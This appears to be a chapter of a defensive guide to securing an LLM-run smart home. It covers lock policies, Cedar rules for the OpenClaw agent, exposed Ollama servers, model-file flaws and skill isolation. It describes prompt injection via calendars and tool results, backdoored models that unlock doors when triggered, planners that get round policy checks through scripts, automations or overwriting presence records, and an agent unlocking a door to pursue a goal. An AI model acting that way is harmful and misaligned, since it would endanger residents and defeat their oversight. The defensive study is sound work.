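| Set the thermostat between 16 and 22 degrees | Yes, within hours | Hours | Discomfort | Anyone |
| Start the vacuum | Yes, at once | Minutes | Noise, or someone trips | Anyone, in the daytime |
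| Lock the front door | Yes, by hand from inside or with a key | Minutes | Someone without a key is stuck outside | Anyone, if the door is shut |
| Switch off the boiler | Not once the pipes have frozen | Hours | A cold house, worst for a small child | An adult, after confirming |
| View the camera or motion history | No | Seconds | Loss of privacy; a burglar learns when the house is empty | An adult, from their own account |
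| Unlock the front door | No, if someone has come in | Seconds | Theft or violence | Separate policy |

An action is reversible only if its consequences can be undone. A door can be relocked in a second, but that doesn't help if a burglar is already inside. Motion sensors and cameras can also cause irreversible harm, even though they move nothing, because nobody can take back what an outsider has learned from them.

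The family's first draft of its rules let an unrecognised voice do only two things, control the lights and call for help, so the planner would have refused the adult who stood in the hall and said, "I'm leaving, lock up and turn the heating down." The table now allows both of those actions from any voice because they are mild enough.

The approval an action needs should also depend on whether it turns a device on or off. Switching the boiler off needs an adult's confirmation, but switching it back on during a frost should need no approval. If the policy check fails and refuses every action, the front door stays secure, but the pipes could freeze because the boiler can't be switched back on.

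### A policy for the front door

The family's policy for the lock is short enough to fit on a card. It depends on who made the request, the time, who is at home, and whether the context contains outside content.

- **Locking:** Accept from anyone if the sensor shows that the door is shut.
- **Unlocking:** Accept only if an adult asks from a phone or laptop signed in to their own account, it is between 07:00 and 22:00, that adult's phone is at home, and no email, calendar entry, web page or other outside text has entered the conversation. Then ask for a PIN on the adult's phone.
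- **Everything else:** Refuse. Refuse also if any of these facts is missing.

The door still opens by hand from the inside and with a key from the outside. Four requests show how the policy works.

| Request | Deciding condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At 18:00 an adult at home types, "Unlock the door, my sister is outside." | All conditions hold | Ask for the PIN, then unlock |
| At 15:00 a voice in the hall says, "Unlock the front door." | Nobody is signed in | Refuse |
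| At 19:00 an adult at home asks about tomorrow's calendar on her phone and says thank you. The model calls for the door to unlock. | Outside text is in the conversation | Refuse |
| At 14:00 an adult at work types, "Let the plumber in." | The adult is not at home | Refuse |

The refusal at 19:00 stops an attack like the one with the calendar invitations without the system having to detect it. If the adult did want the door open, she can ask in a new conversation.

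The refusal at 15:00 may inconvenience an adult whose hands are full of shopping. The refusal at 14:00 blocks a legitimate request, since the plumber is real and the adult is entitled to let him in. The family could drop the condition about being at home, but someone who broke into the adult's account remotely would then be closer to opening the door. The family could instead give the plumber a door code that works for one hour, which doesn't involve the planner.

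The policy depends on information that can be wrong. For example, someone who goes out without their phone can still appear to be at home. If the planner holds a token for the general interface, it can also overwrite the hub's record of who is home and then pass a check that relies on that record. Policy checks therefore have to use information from a source that the planner can't write to.

A refusal should state only that the planner can't carry out the request. A reply such as "I can't unlock the door because nobody is home" reveals to anyone at the satellite, or outside an open window, that the house is empty.

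### Windley's Cedar design

In *Childproofing the Control Plane*, Windley writes such rules for Home Assistant and an AI agent called OpenClaw, using Cedar, a language for access rules. The agent's software sends each proposed tool call to Cedar before running it, and Cedar allows or denies it. Each request specifies who is asking, the action, the device, and circumstances such as the hour. The same request always gets the same decision, however persuasive the text that led the model to make it.

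One of his rules forbids OpenClaw from unlocking any door. Another lets it change lights and heating. A third lets it warm the bedroom only when someone is home and the time is between 18:00 and midnight. He also forbids lasting changes, such as switching off an automation. Any action that no rule permits is refused by default.

Windley gives two reasons to set the rules before anything goes wrong. First, an agent told to "make the house comfortable" might unlock a door to improve airflow, because nothing in the goal rules it out. Second, owners extend an agent's powers for convenience, from the lights to the heating to the garage, until it has close to an administrator's authority. These powers can also grow without anyone in the house changing a setting, because a hub that uses tools from an outside service fetches that service's list of tools again every 30 minutes, according to Home Assistant's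 *Model Context Protocol Client*.

Every rule names OpenClaw, not a resident, as the requester, so the rules treat a parent's request and the child's the same way. This does no harm for the front door, because that rule refuses everyone. A family that wanted the conditional policy above would have to add the resident and the outside text to the context that Cedar receives.

The garage rule has a different fault and would probably never match a real command. It forbids `garage.open_door`, but the action is named `cover.open_cover` in Windley's own list of Home Assistant's operations. The rule also checks whether the device is the group of garage devices, when it should check whether the device belongs to that group. Because the system refuses actions by default, the garage still stays shut until someone adds a broad permission and relies on this rule to exclude the garage. The family should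 test a rule by requesting the action it forbids.

Windley says he had not yet connected the three programs when he published the design in February 2026. He offers an argument and sample rules, but no measurements. The nearest thing to a test comes from another field. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) had language models propose network defences from a catalogue of ten, while fixed code made the final choice. In runs of 500 and 1,000 decisions, the system never activated conflicting defences. The code was written to guarantee this, so the result shows that the split can work in practice but is little evidence of whether the choices were wise.

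### Ways around a policy check

A policy check evaluates each call separately, based on its name and values. Several ordinary smart-home features let an action pass this check under another name.

According to Home Assistant, an exposed script appears to the model as a single tool, which the model picks by its description. Suppose the family writes a "welcome home" script that turns on the hall light, raises the heating and unlocks the door. If the policy forbids unlocking the door but permits "welcome home", the planner can still unlock it by running the script. Power LLM, an extension for Home Assistant, lets the model write its own scripts and run them immediately. The extension can try to verify that these scripts refer only to exposed entities, but the check has limitations, according to its documentation.

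The general interface offers an even more direct way around a rule about unlocking. A planner that may send broker messages can send a command directly to the lock, and the rule will not apply because the call is named "publish".

**Delayed actions.** Software outside the built-in interface can let a model write automations. For example, the MCP server in jango-blockchained's *Generic tools* has a tool that creates, updates and deletes them. If the planner creates an automation to unlock the door at 2 a.m., nothing is unlocked when the automation is created, and the planner isn't involved when it runs. The hub's own voice assistant also accepts delayed commands such as "turn off the TV in 15 minutes", according to Home Assistant. If the policy checks who is home when somebody gives the command, different people may be home when it runs.

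Checking every command just before the hub sends it to the lock, whatever triggered it, fixes both problems. The family's own automations then need explicit permission too, which means more work. Where this check isn't possible, the family has to restrict each script as tightly as its most dangerous command requires, and deny the planner any tool that writes automations.

Actions that are harmless individually can reveal sensitive information when combined. A planner may read the thermostat, the lights and the motion sensors without breaking any rule. If the heating has been at 12 degrees since Saturday, no lamp has been on and nothing has moved, the combined readings suggest that no one is home. Windley describes a gradient of sensitivity from "Kitchen lights are on" to "No one is home and the alarm is disarmed", and points out that an agent has no inherent sense of where a statement falls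 on it.

Household information can leave the house when the hub gives the same planner both device controls and an outside tool such as web search. An innocent search for "how to keep pipes from freezing during a two-week holiday" suggests to the search provider that the house will be empty for two weeks. Rules that check each call on its own won't reliably catch this. Exposing fewer sensors to the planner helps, as does keeping outside tools out of any session that can read the sensors.

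### Asking a resident first

A person asked to confirm an action can notice what a rule misses. Google added confirmation to Gemini after the calendar attacks. According to Home Assistant, Claude asks for permission before it uses one of the hub's tools, unless the user has chosen to always allow it. This request comes from the AI application and the hub doesn't require it, so another application with the same login could act without asking.

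Narisetty and colleagues warned that people tire of approving things. If the planner asks before switching any lamp, an adult will say yes twenty times a day and will probably approve the next request without reading it. The table of actions keeps these requests rare by requiring approval only for unlocking the door and switching off the boiler, perhaps a few times a week.

Even if the system rarely asks for confirmation, its questions can be unclear. A tired person might not understand what "Allow 'turn off' for front door?" would do. "Unlock the front door now? Requested from the laptop at 21:40" gives an adult who hasn't used the laptop all evening a reason to refuse. Ordinary software should write this text from the tool call, because a model that has been misled can write a misleading question. If one question covers several actions, such as "Get the house ready for the evening?", the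 adult may approve unlocking the door along with turning on the lights.

Spoken confirmation is weaker still. The hub can ask a question aloud, and Home Assistant's *Start conversation on satellite* describes how extra instructions help the model interpret a short reply such as yes or no. The model therefore decides whether the reply permits its own action. The satellite also can't identify who replied. Spoken confirmation is good enough for turning on lights, but not for unlocking the door. The door's PIN should never pass through the planner.

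### Delays, undo and physical limits

A delay suits actions that cause harm slowly. Before switching off the boiler, the hub can send both adults a message with a cancel button and wait ten minutes. That wait makes no practical difference to heating, and a mistaken command does no damage in that time. The same delay would make the lock useless to a resident waiting outside, and a cancel button doesn't protect residents who are asleep.

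Undo works for lights and the thermostat if the hub has kept the earlier setting and somebody notices the change. The nearest equivalent for the door is a lock that closes again after thirty seconds, which can't reverse an entry but gives a thief who isn't already waiting outside less time to get in.

Limits built into a device are cruder but much harder to get around, because they hold even if the planner, the policy check and the hub all fail. A boiler with its own frost protection starts when the water gets close to freezing, regardless of the hub's last command, as long as the hub's switch hasn't cut its power. A camera with a sliding cover records no images when the cover is shut. A lock that can close by motor but needs a hand or a key to open can't be opened by an instruction hidden in an email.

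The drawback is that such a device allows no exceptions. The family can't unlock the door remotely at all, even when a neighbour needs to get in to turn off a leaking tap. This matters little in the example house, which has door codes for such cases.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Planners also choose wrong actions when no one intends harm. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl, 2025) tested language models on scheduling a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger for the cheapest times of day. One model coordinated the work, and three specialist agents based on the same model each planned for one appliance. The agents used real Austrian electricity prices for each quarter of an hour, and the researchers compared the schedules with the best possible ones, calculated by conventional methods.

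All three models tested planned perfectly for a single appliance. With three appliances, only Llama-3.3-70B found the cheapest schedule in every scenario, while Qwen-3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B struggled to coordinate them all. The largest model was among those that struggled, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. A family that tries out its planner one device at a time could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will handle a request involving several, such as "lock up and turn the heating down". The models were also unreliable at answering analytical questions until the researchers told them which steps to follow.

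El Makroum and colleagues also cite an earlier system by Michelon and colleagues, which turned conversation into settings for a home's energy controls. It got 88% of the settings right, and the rest were missing or wrong. These errors occurred without an attack, as did those in Zhang and colleagues' household scenes, where every model missed the real fall.

These measurements cover wasted money, missed settings and failures to call for help. None gives the rate at which a planner mistakenly unlocks a door or switches off a boiler, so the family can't put a number on that risk. The local model in the cupboard may well do worse than the ones in the energy study. The default model in Home Assistant's *Ollama* integration is a version of Qwen 3 with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), an eighth of the size of the smallest model that El Makroum and colleagues tested.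 The integration's documentation recommends exposing fewer than 25 entities to a local model and warns that smaller models make more mistakes. However, Home Assistant reported in 2025 that recent local models performed nearly as well as the large cloud models in its own tests when run with at least 8 GB of graphics memory.

With a short list of exposed entities, the model has fewer devices to confuse, and fewer of them can cause harm if it does. The policy check catches some of the remaining mistakes, such as a thermostat setting of 71 from a model that used Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, but it can't catch omissions. If the planner turns the heating down but doesn't lock the door, there is no call for the check to refuse, and the door stays unlocked all day. The fixed rule that locks the door when the last phone leaves the house can cover that case.

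## The personal computer and the local server

The policy check for the front door runs on the mini-PC, and the family's rules are in a file on the same machine. Anyone who can edit that file can let the planner unlock the door at night without fooling the model. The policy also accepts requests from the laptop that it would refuse from a voice in the hall, so the laptop's security matters too. The host boundary separates these programs and files from third-party software and from anyone who can use the machines.

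### What the two machines hold

| Item | Who can reach it | What its loss gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Model software and model files | Programs on the mini-PC; the whole home network, if the software listens there | Free use of the model, a chance to swap it for another, perhaps fragments of conversations |
| Planner | The residents, its add-ons, anyone whose text it reads | Email, calendar, saved notes and the planner's access to the hub |
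| Hub | Signed-in accounts and the integrations that run inside it | Control of the devices, and a history of when the house is empty |
| Browser on the laptop | Anyone at the unlocked laptop, browser extensions, other programs in the same account | Open sessions with the mail service, the hub and device makers |
| Add-ons | Their authors, and anyone who takes over an author's account | Whatever the program they extend can reach |
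| Logs | Administrators and any program with permission to read them | Requests, parts of emails, the times when people come and go |
| Backups | Anyone who can open the place that holds the copies | Nearly everything above, as it stood on the day of the copy |
| Credentials | Programs in the account that owns them | Access from anywhere, even after the family gets the machine back |

Logs and backups are easy to forget because nobody uses them day to day. If the planner records its whole context for troubleshooting, the log still contains an adult's medical appointment after she deletes the email that mentioned it.

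### Services that listen on the machine itself

A model server such as Ollama waits for requests from other programs. If it listens only on 127.0.0.1 (localhost), only programs on the same machine can connect to it, but they can usually do so from any user account. A malicious add-on on the mini-PC can therefore send requests to the model as easily as the planner can.

A web page can sometimes send requests to localhost too, because its code runs in the browser, which is a program on the machine. Browsers normally stop the page from reading the response unless the service allows it, but the request itself can still change something. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the attacker makes a web address lead first to their own server and then to localhost. The browser may treat both as one site and let the page read the responses as well.

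A service can protect itself by checking which site a request comes from and requiring a key that the page doesn't have. Some browsers also ask the user before letting a public page contact a local address. In the example house, the risk is mainly on the laptop because nobody browses the web on the mini-PC.

If the family wants the laptop to use the model on the mini-PC, the server has to listen on the home network. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, has a switch for this, described in its *Serve on Local Network* documentation. The child's tablet, the cleaner's phone and the vacuum can then connect to the server too. Whether they also need a key depends on the software. The table draws on the documentation of Ollama, LM Studio and Jan, a similar program documented in *Local API Server*.

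| Model server | Where it listens by default | Login by default |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | The machine itself | None |
| LM Studio | The machine itself | None, but the owner can require tokens from version 0.4.0 |
| Jan | The machine itself | A key that the owner chooses |

Containers can undo the first of these defaults. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the sample command for running Ollama in Docker, the most common container software, opens its port to other machines. Blocking the port in ufw, a common Linux firewall, doesn't help, because Docker routes the traffic around it. The owner has to tell Docker to attach the port to 127.0.0.1. Even then, other devices on the same local network could reach the port in Docker versions before 28.0.0.

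### How many model servers are open to the internet

The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, according to Cornelißen. On 4,209 of them (54.8%), the list of installed models contained signs that outsiders had accessed the server. Some entries were markers that a stranger had left to record a successful visit. Others were models that the server had fetched from a stranger's address, which showed the stranger that the server accepted commands and could make outside connections. On 55 servers, the entries contained the locations of password files and other secrets, though Rapid7 had no proof that anyone had obtained the files.

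Other counts are much higher, mainly because they measure different things. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reported 12,269 servers without a login in February 2026. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* found 175,000 over 293 days, of which 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. The total includes machines that appeared only briefly, and may count a home connection twice if its address changed. Nearly half of the servers it found had models set up to call tools. LeakIX and Rapid7 scanned in different ways, so the fall from LeakIX's figure to Rapid7's doesn't show that owners became more careful.

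Some counts also cover other AI software. Censys, which scans the internet, found 44 AI products on 267,915 addresses in July 2026, up 63% in nine months, according to Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a VPN company counted 36,769 exposed AI services and found a login page in front of only 2%.

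A home router normally blocks connections from outside, so a family's server usually becomes visible only after someone opens a port or sets up a tunnel. Attackers can find the server even if the port is open for only one evening. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, runs decoy servers, and the median time before one received its first attack on AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. The fastest attack came after 87 seconds, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026).

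Some intruders want only the computer's processing power. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes malware that mined cryptocurrency on infected machines and used them to find more victims. Most victims seemed to be running outdated versions of AI software such as Ollama and LiteLLM. A household might use LiteLLM, which forwards requests to several model providers, to switch to another model when one fails. LiteLLM would then hold the household's API keys for all of those providers.

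An open Ollama server can also cost its owner money. Cornelißen reports that 79% of the open servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's own cloud. If the owner has signed in, a stranger could use those models on the owner's account. Rapid7 didn't test how many owners had signed in. A family that wants only local models can turn off Ollama's cloud functions.

The family can test whether its server is reachable from the internet by trying to connect from a phone with the Wi-Fi off. A response shows that it is, but a failed connection doesn't rule this out, because the server may still be reachable through another port, a tunnel or an IPv6 address.

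### Model files

Some model files can run code on the machine that opens them. Many older models come as Python pickle files, which can contain instructions that Python runs when it loads the file. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only the model's numbers and a description of how they fit together. GGUF, the format Ollama usually uses, also holds only data, so opening a GGUF file should not run any code its author wrote.

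A model file can still be dangerous if the program that opens it has a fault. A GGUF file lists where each block of numbers begins and how long it is. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) describes a flaw that an attacker can exploit with a file that lists positions beyond its own end. Ollama then reads past the end of the file into neighbouring memory, which may hold parts of the family's conversations. The attacker must be able to send the file to the server but doesn't need a login. The 300,000 in the title is an estimate by Cyera, the company that reported the flaw, and is far higher than the number Rapid7 found open in November. Version 0.17.1 fixed the problem, but the security blog Borecraft complained that nobody had told most affected owners to upgrade.

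A safe format also doesn't guarantee that the model behaves safely. An attacker can train a model to act normally until it encounters a particular phrase, and then to write a tool call that unlocks the front door. A GGUF file can also include a template for arranging the context, and an attacker could add a standing instruction to that template. The survey *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a study that hid tampered models inside add-ons for AI agents and reported high success rates, but in a simulation rather than a real add-on store.

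A few test questions are unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger in a model. A checksum, a short number calculated from the file, can show that the family received what the publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest. The family's main protection is that a tampered model, like an untampered one that misinterprets a request, can only write text. If it writes a call to open the door, the policy check refuses that call, as it would the same call from any other source.

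A tampered model can also get onto the server without the family choosing to download it. Anyone who can reach an Ollama server without a login can load, copy and create models on it. An intruder might give a tampered model the name that the planner uses, which would require no change to the planner's own settings.

### Skills, and the case of OpenClaw

A skill is an add-on that gives an AI agent a new ability, such as paying invoices. It may contain code, written instructions for the model, or both. Ruan and colleagues point out that a poisoned skill can do its advertised job while also doing something else. The family therefore can't assume a skill is safe because it works.

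OpenClaw, the agent in Windley's design, shows what skills can reach. It runs on the owner's computer, takes requests through messaging apps and can use email, files and the command line. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) calls it the most widely deployed personal AI agent of early 2026. The first version with a control panel appeared on 5 January. According to Help Net Security, Censys found two panels exposed to the internet six days later and 85,478 by 7 April.

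OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, holds the credentials and passes requests to the model. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, it listens only for connections from the same machine by default, and won't listen more widely without a working login. OpenClaw's *Security* warns that the prebuilt container images listen more widely by default.

There are few barriers behind the gateway. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that each gateway is designed for one trusted person or a group who trust each other. By default, the agent can run any command on the computer without asking. Everyone who can message the agent shares its authority. An agent running without isolation can also read the conversations of every other agent on the gateway, including those with other people.

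If the whole family used one gateway, the child could ask the agent to do anything an adult could, and one adult could use it to read the other's conversations. OpenClaw advises people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways, preferably under separate user accounts or on separate machines.

According to the same document, OpenClaw doesn't treat an injected instruction as a vulnerability unless it also gets past a login, a policy or the isolation. This is consistent with its advice to assume the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage. But it means the official list of vulnerabilities leaves out the calendar attack that worries this family most, so a short list is weak evidence that the family is safe.

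One flaw that did qualify concerned the gateway's settings. OpenClaw let the model change some of them and kept a list of those it must not change. Developers added new settings without adding them to the list, so a manipulated model could save changes to how commands ran or where credentials went, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*. A list of permitted changes would have been safer, because the model could not have changed a new setting until someone added it to the list.

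### What the OpenClaw tests found

In *From Assistant to Double Agent*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a real copy of OpenClaw in an isolated test environment. They picked 131 skills from its public registry that had risky abilities, such as sending email, transferring money and writing files. For each skill, the user made an unrelated request, and a tool then returned a result containing an injected instruction to use the chosen skill. The attack succeeded if the agent used that skill.

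The researchers tried five wordings of the instruction. The table shows the success rates for the most effective, which combined the other four.

| Model | No defence | Markers around outside text | Protective text around the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.8% | 33.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.9% | 30.4% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7% | 25.9% | 17.1% |

The agent used a skill in at least 93.8% of trials under every condition, so the attack mostly changed which skill it chose. A family that monitored only how often its planner used skills would not notice the attack.

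In separate tests, the attacker wrote to the agent directly and tried to change an entry in its long-term memory. This worked in 60% to 72% of cases without a defence, and in 17% to 20% when the agent had instructions forbidding such changes. Each test had only 40 cases. In the example house, this attacker could be anyone with permission to message the planner.

The study measured how easily outside text could make the agent misuse the 131 skills. It doesn't show that the skills themselves were malicious. The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as success, since its definition requires only that the agent call the skill, but its discussion requires a change in the environment. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist such text better.

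*Your Agent, Their Asset* tested 12 attack scenarios on a live copy of OpenClaw, using newer models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. With the strongest of three defences, attacks on the agent's capabilities still succeeded 63.8% of the time. Locking the agent's files blocked 97% of malicious changes, but it also blocked the changes the owner wanted. A household could live with this restriction more easily than a company could, by unlocking the files for a few minutes when an adult installs or updates something.

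With a poisoned skill already installed, attacks succeeded 10.2% of the time against the self-revising defence that Ruan and colleagues built. Because a skill may run every day for a year, even that rate could lead to repeated successful attacks.

Wang and colleagues excluded direct attacks on the operating system from their study, so their results cover what a skill can do by influencing the model, but not what the skill's code can do to the computer.

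### Hub integrations

Home Assistant integrations also raise the second problem, and because they are code, they can do harm without a language model. Corno and Mannella wrote plug-ins that could read and change another plug-in's secret, because all the plug-ins ran inside the hub's core software. The hub has to store device logins in a form it can use, so code running inside the hub can probably use them too. A malicious lamp integration could send a command to the lock that bypasses the planner and its policy check.

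An update can make an integration unsafe after it has been installed. An adult may read the reviews before installing it, but two years later its author may have sold the project or had the password to it stolen. The family should remove integrations it no longer uses and prefer those that come with the hub. Before updating one from an outside author, it should read what has changed. Delaying every update isn't safer, because it leaves known flaws unfixed.

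### What a malicious add-on can reach

If an adult installs a recipe skill that contains hidden code, and the planner runs on the mini-PC without isolation, the code has all the planner's permissions and can use them without any model making a mistake. It can read the email password, the cloud provider's key and the hub token, which gives broad control of the house. It can then send these credentials to its author, edit the policy file and install something that survives the skill's removal.

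The table shows what each protection changes when the family uses it alone.

| Protection | Without it, the skill can | With it, the skill can't | It can still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Read and change all the planner's files | Open files that belong to other accounts | Contact local services and the internet |
| Container | See the machine's other programs and folders | See anything outside the folders shared with it | Use any connection the container has |
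| Restricted outgoing connections | Send what it finds to any address | Contact an address that isn't on the list | Delete files, or send data through a permitted service |
| Secret storage | Copy passwords from a settings file | Read them from the disk | Request them, if it runs as the program that owns them |

The protections work much better together. The recipe skill has little to steal and nowhere to send it if it runs in a container under its own account, with no secrets and no internet connection. OpenClaw's standard container comes close to this, with no network connection, a read-only main file system, and no administrative powers for its programs. The container is off by default, so the family has to turn it on. An OpenClaw command shows which isolation is in force.

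People often weaken a container for convenience. If a skill needs recipes from the web, the family should let it connect only to the recipe site. If the family shares the whole home folder to save time, the container hides almost none of their files from the skill. Sharing Docker's control connection is worse, because a program that can command Docker can usually start a new container with access to the entire machine. Containers can also have flaws. In 2026, researchers at the security company TrendAI demonstrated a way to break out of Docker Desktop on Windows, according to Voice&Data's *AI infrastructure opens new gateways to cloud compromise*. A separate small computer for risky add-ons gives stronger protection, if the family is willing to run one.

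Approval prompts are no substitute for isolation. OpenClaw says its prompts help confirm what the owner intended but don't isolate the agent from the machine. A permitted program may load code that the approval check never examined.

The common weak point for secrets is a settings file. OpenClaw can store the keys for model providers in one, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends the operating system's keychain, which encrypts secrets and releases them to approved programs. This protects them from someone who steals the disk and from programs running under other user accounts, but not from malicious code inside an approved program.

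Keeping the secret from the add-on is safer. When OpenClaw rents a temporary cloud machine, its gateway keeps the long-term keys and forwards requests to the model from the worker on that machine. The worker gets only a credential that expires after ten minutes. A family could do the same with a small program that holds the hub token and accepts only commands for the lights. The recipe skill could still turn the lights off, but it couldn't steal the token.

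None of this stops a skill that consists only of written instructions. Its text enters the planner's context, and the planner acts on it with the planner's own permissions. A container around the skill has no effect because there is no code to contain. The remaining protections are the policy check and a short list of tools.

### A stolen laptop or server

*Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw agents and Home Assistant running in a working home, and lists physical access to a device and a compromised skill among the ways an attacker could get in. A burglar may want only the hardware, but whoever buys it can read the data on it.

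Full-disk encryption protects the data on a stolen computer if the machine is off and the thief doesn't have the password. A login password alone doesn't, because the thief can move the disk to another computer. Encrypting the laptop is almost no trouble for the family. Encryption doesn't protect a laptop that is open and signed in, so the laptop should lock itself after a few minutes without use.

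Disk encryption is harder on the mini-PC, which has to restart by itself after a power cut. If an adult must type a password first, the house has no hub until someone comes home, possibly during a frost. A security chip in the machine can release the key automatically. This protects the data if someone removes the disk, but a thief who takes the whole mini-PC also has the chip, so the computer starts normally and only its login protects the data. For most families, the automatic start is probably worth the risk if they keep the mini-PC out of sight and store as few credentials on it as possible.

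### Backups

A backup of the hub can contain device logins, access tokens and months of history, so it needs encryption as much as the mini-PC does. The family should keep the key somewhere other than the mini-PC, or they won't be able to restore the hub if the mini-PC is stolen. One copy of the backup should be offline or stored where the mini-PC can add files but not delete them. Otherwise a malicious add-on with the planner's permissions may erase the backups too.

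Restoring a backup can bring back old problems. If the malicious skill arrived in March and the family noticed it in May, the April backup contains it. An old backup may also restore the account of the lodger who moved out. After a theft, restoring a backup to the new mini-PC can make the stolen tokens valid again, because the restored hub accepts the same tokens as the stolen one. The family should delete those tokens from the restored hub before connecting it to the lock.

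### The order in which to revoke credentials

An intruder may use stolen credentials within seconds. Infobae describes an AI agent that broke into one of AWS's decoys, found a tool that supplied cloud credentials and tried them in under ten seconds. A family can't respond that fast, but it may have a day or two if a burglar steals the laptop to sell it. The family should start by securing whatever can open the house, and should secure its email account before any account whose password can be reset by email.

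If the machine is still in the house, the adults should first disconnect it from the network and save its logs and list of add-ons. They should do everything else on a device that neither the thief nor the add-on has ever controlled.

1. **The hub and the door.** End the machine's sessions on the hub, revoke its tokens and change any door codes stored on it. If the thief took the hub itself, skip to the next step but change the codes at the lock.
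2. **Email and the password manager.** Change the passwords and sign out all devices.
3. **Device makers' accounts.** Begin with the lock and the camera.
4. **Cloud providers.** Revoke the keys and look for charges that nobody recognises. Ollama's keys, for example, never expire, so a stolen one works until someone revokes it.
5. **The Wi-Fi and the message broker.** These passwords are mainly useful to someone near the house or already on its network, where one hijacked device can be used against others.

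Revoking a stolen token doesn't remove what the intruder created with it, so the adults should also look for new accounts and tokens on the hub, automations that neither of them wrote, and rules that forward their email to someone else.

An infected machine needs a fresh installation before anyone enters new credentials on it. Cornelißen advises against simply deleting the suspicious model or copying the old configuration back unchecked. If the recipe skill's hidden code is still on the mini-PC when an adult enters the new hub token, the code's author gets the new token too.

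## Cloud providers and the switch between local and cloud models

Revoking a cloud provider's key stops new requests, but the provider may still have copies of earlier ones. The family needs to know what each cloud request contains, who may keep it, and whether the planner can switch to a cloud model without notifying anyone.

### What one request can disclose

Suppose an adult says "Turn off the TV" while the fallback is active. The sentence itself discloses very little, but the planner's software sends a list of devices with it, because the model can't write the tool call without knowing what the hub calls the TV. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) examines a working home-automation system that includes its complete device list in every prompt for a device command. Those prompts averaged 28,122 tokens (words or pieces of words), though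 the request itself might be four words long.

| Part of the request | What the provider could learn |
|---|---|
| Device names | The child's name, the layout of the house, which room has a safe |
| Device states | Whether anyone is home, whether the door is locked |
| Automations | When the family gets up, leaves and goes to bed |
| Transcript | What someone said near the satellite, including remarks meant for somebody else |
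| Email and calendar text | Medical appointments, holidays, and the private affairs of people who wrote to the family |
| Camera images | Faces, possessions, who visits |
| Recent conversation | Earlier requests, including some that the hub handled at home |

The last row reflects how Home Assistant lets its built-in command matching share recent commands with the language model, so that "Add rice" makes sense after "Add milk to my shopping list". If the model runs in the cloud, a command that the hub matched locally can later leave the house as part of this history.

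Some features also send data when nobody is talking to the assistant. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* gives an example that counts chickens by sending a camera snapshot to a model every five minutes, or 288 a day. An optional "Suggest" button gets a name for a new automation by sending a model its text and the titles of all existing automations. A household can choose one default model for such tasks and later move them all to another with a single click. If the old model was local and the new one is in the cloud, the switch also starts sending the camera pictures to the cloud provider.

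### What the provider may keep

A provider usually sells the same model in two ways. A consumer account gives a person access through an app or website, and a programming interface gives software access through a key. The planner in the example house uses a key. The two products often have separate terms, so a privacy setting in the app may not affect requests made with the key.

Home Assistant users tend to use a simpler rule. In the forum thread *Privacy concerns using an LLM with Assist?*, one user says that free cloud models collect everything for training, while paid ones promise by contract not to, as long as the owner never turns on data sharing. The person who asked the question answers that they already pay the provider "for other purposes". This shows where the rule can mislead, because a paid chat subscription may not come with the same promises as a paid key. Providers also revise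 their terms. The family should read the provider's own page for the exact product it uses, keep a dated copy, and look for answers to these questions:

- Does the provider train models on requests by default, and where is the setting that stops it?
- How long does it keep requests, and does it keep any for longer, such as those its abuse filters flag?
- Can its staff or contractors read them?
- When a user deletes a conversation, when does the provider delete its own copy?
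- Which other companies receive the request?

Whether a provider stores the family's data and whether it trains on that data are separate questions. A provider that never trains on the family's calendar may still store it for a month, during which an intruder could access it or a court could order the provider to hand it over.

The question about other companies matters most when a household uses an intermediary. OpenRouter gives Home Assistant access to more than 400 models through one account, so a request goes to OpenRouter and then to the company that runs the model. The name of an open model doesn't show where it runs. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* used OpenRouter for its open models after an attempt to run them with Ollama ran out of memory.

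Even good terms bind only the provider and its customer. The cleaner and the people who email the family never agreed to them.

### What an observer can infer from encrypted traffic

Encryption stops the family's internet provider, or anyone else on the route, from reading a request, but it doesn't hide how much data passes or when. With the usual encryption, a message is as long as the original text plus a small fixed amount. Cloud models also tend to stream their answers, sending each piece as soon as it is ready. An observer therefore sees packets whose sizes and timing depend on the words in the answer.

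McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether the sizes and timing of encrypted packets are enough to reveal the topic of a question. They put 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering to 28 commercial models, repeating each one many times, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the packet data. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines finding the target conversations with avoiding false alarms. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%), perhaps because these models send more words in each packet.

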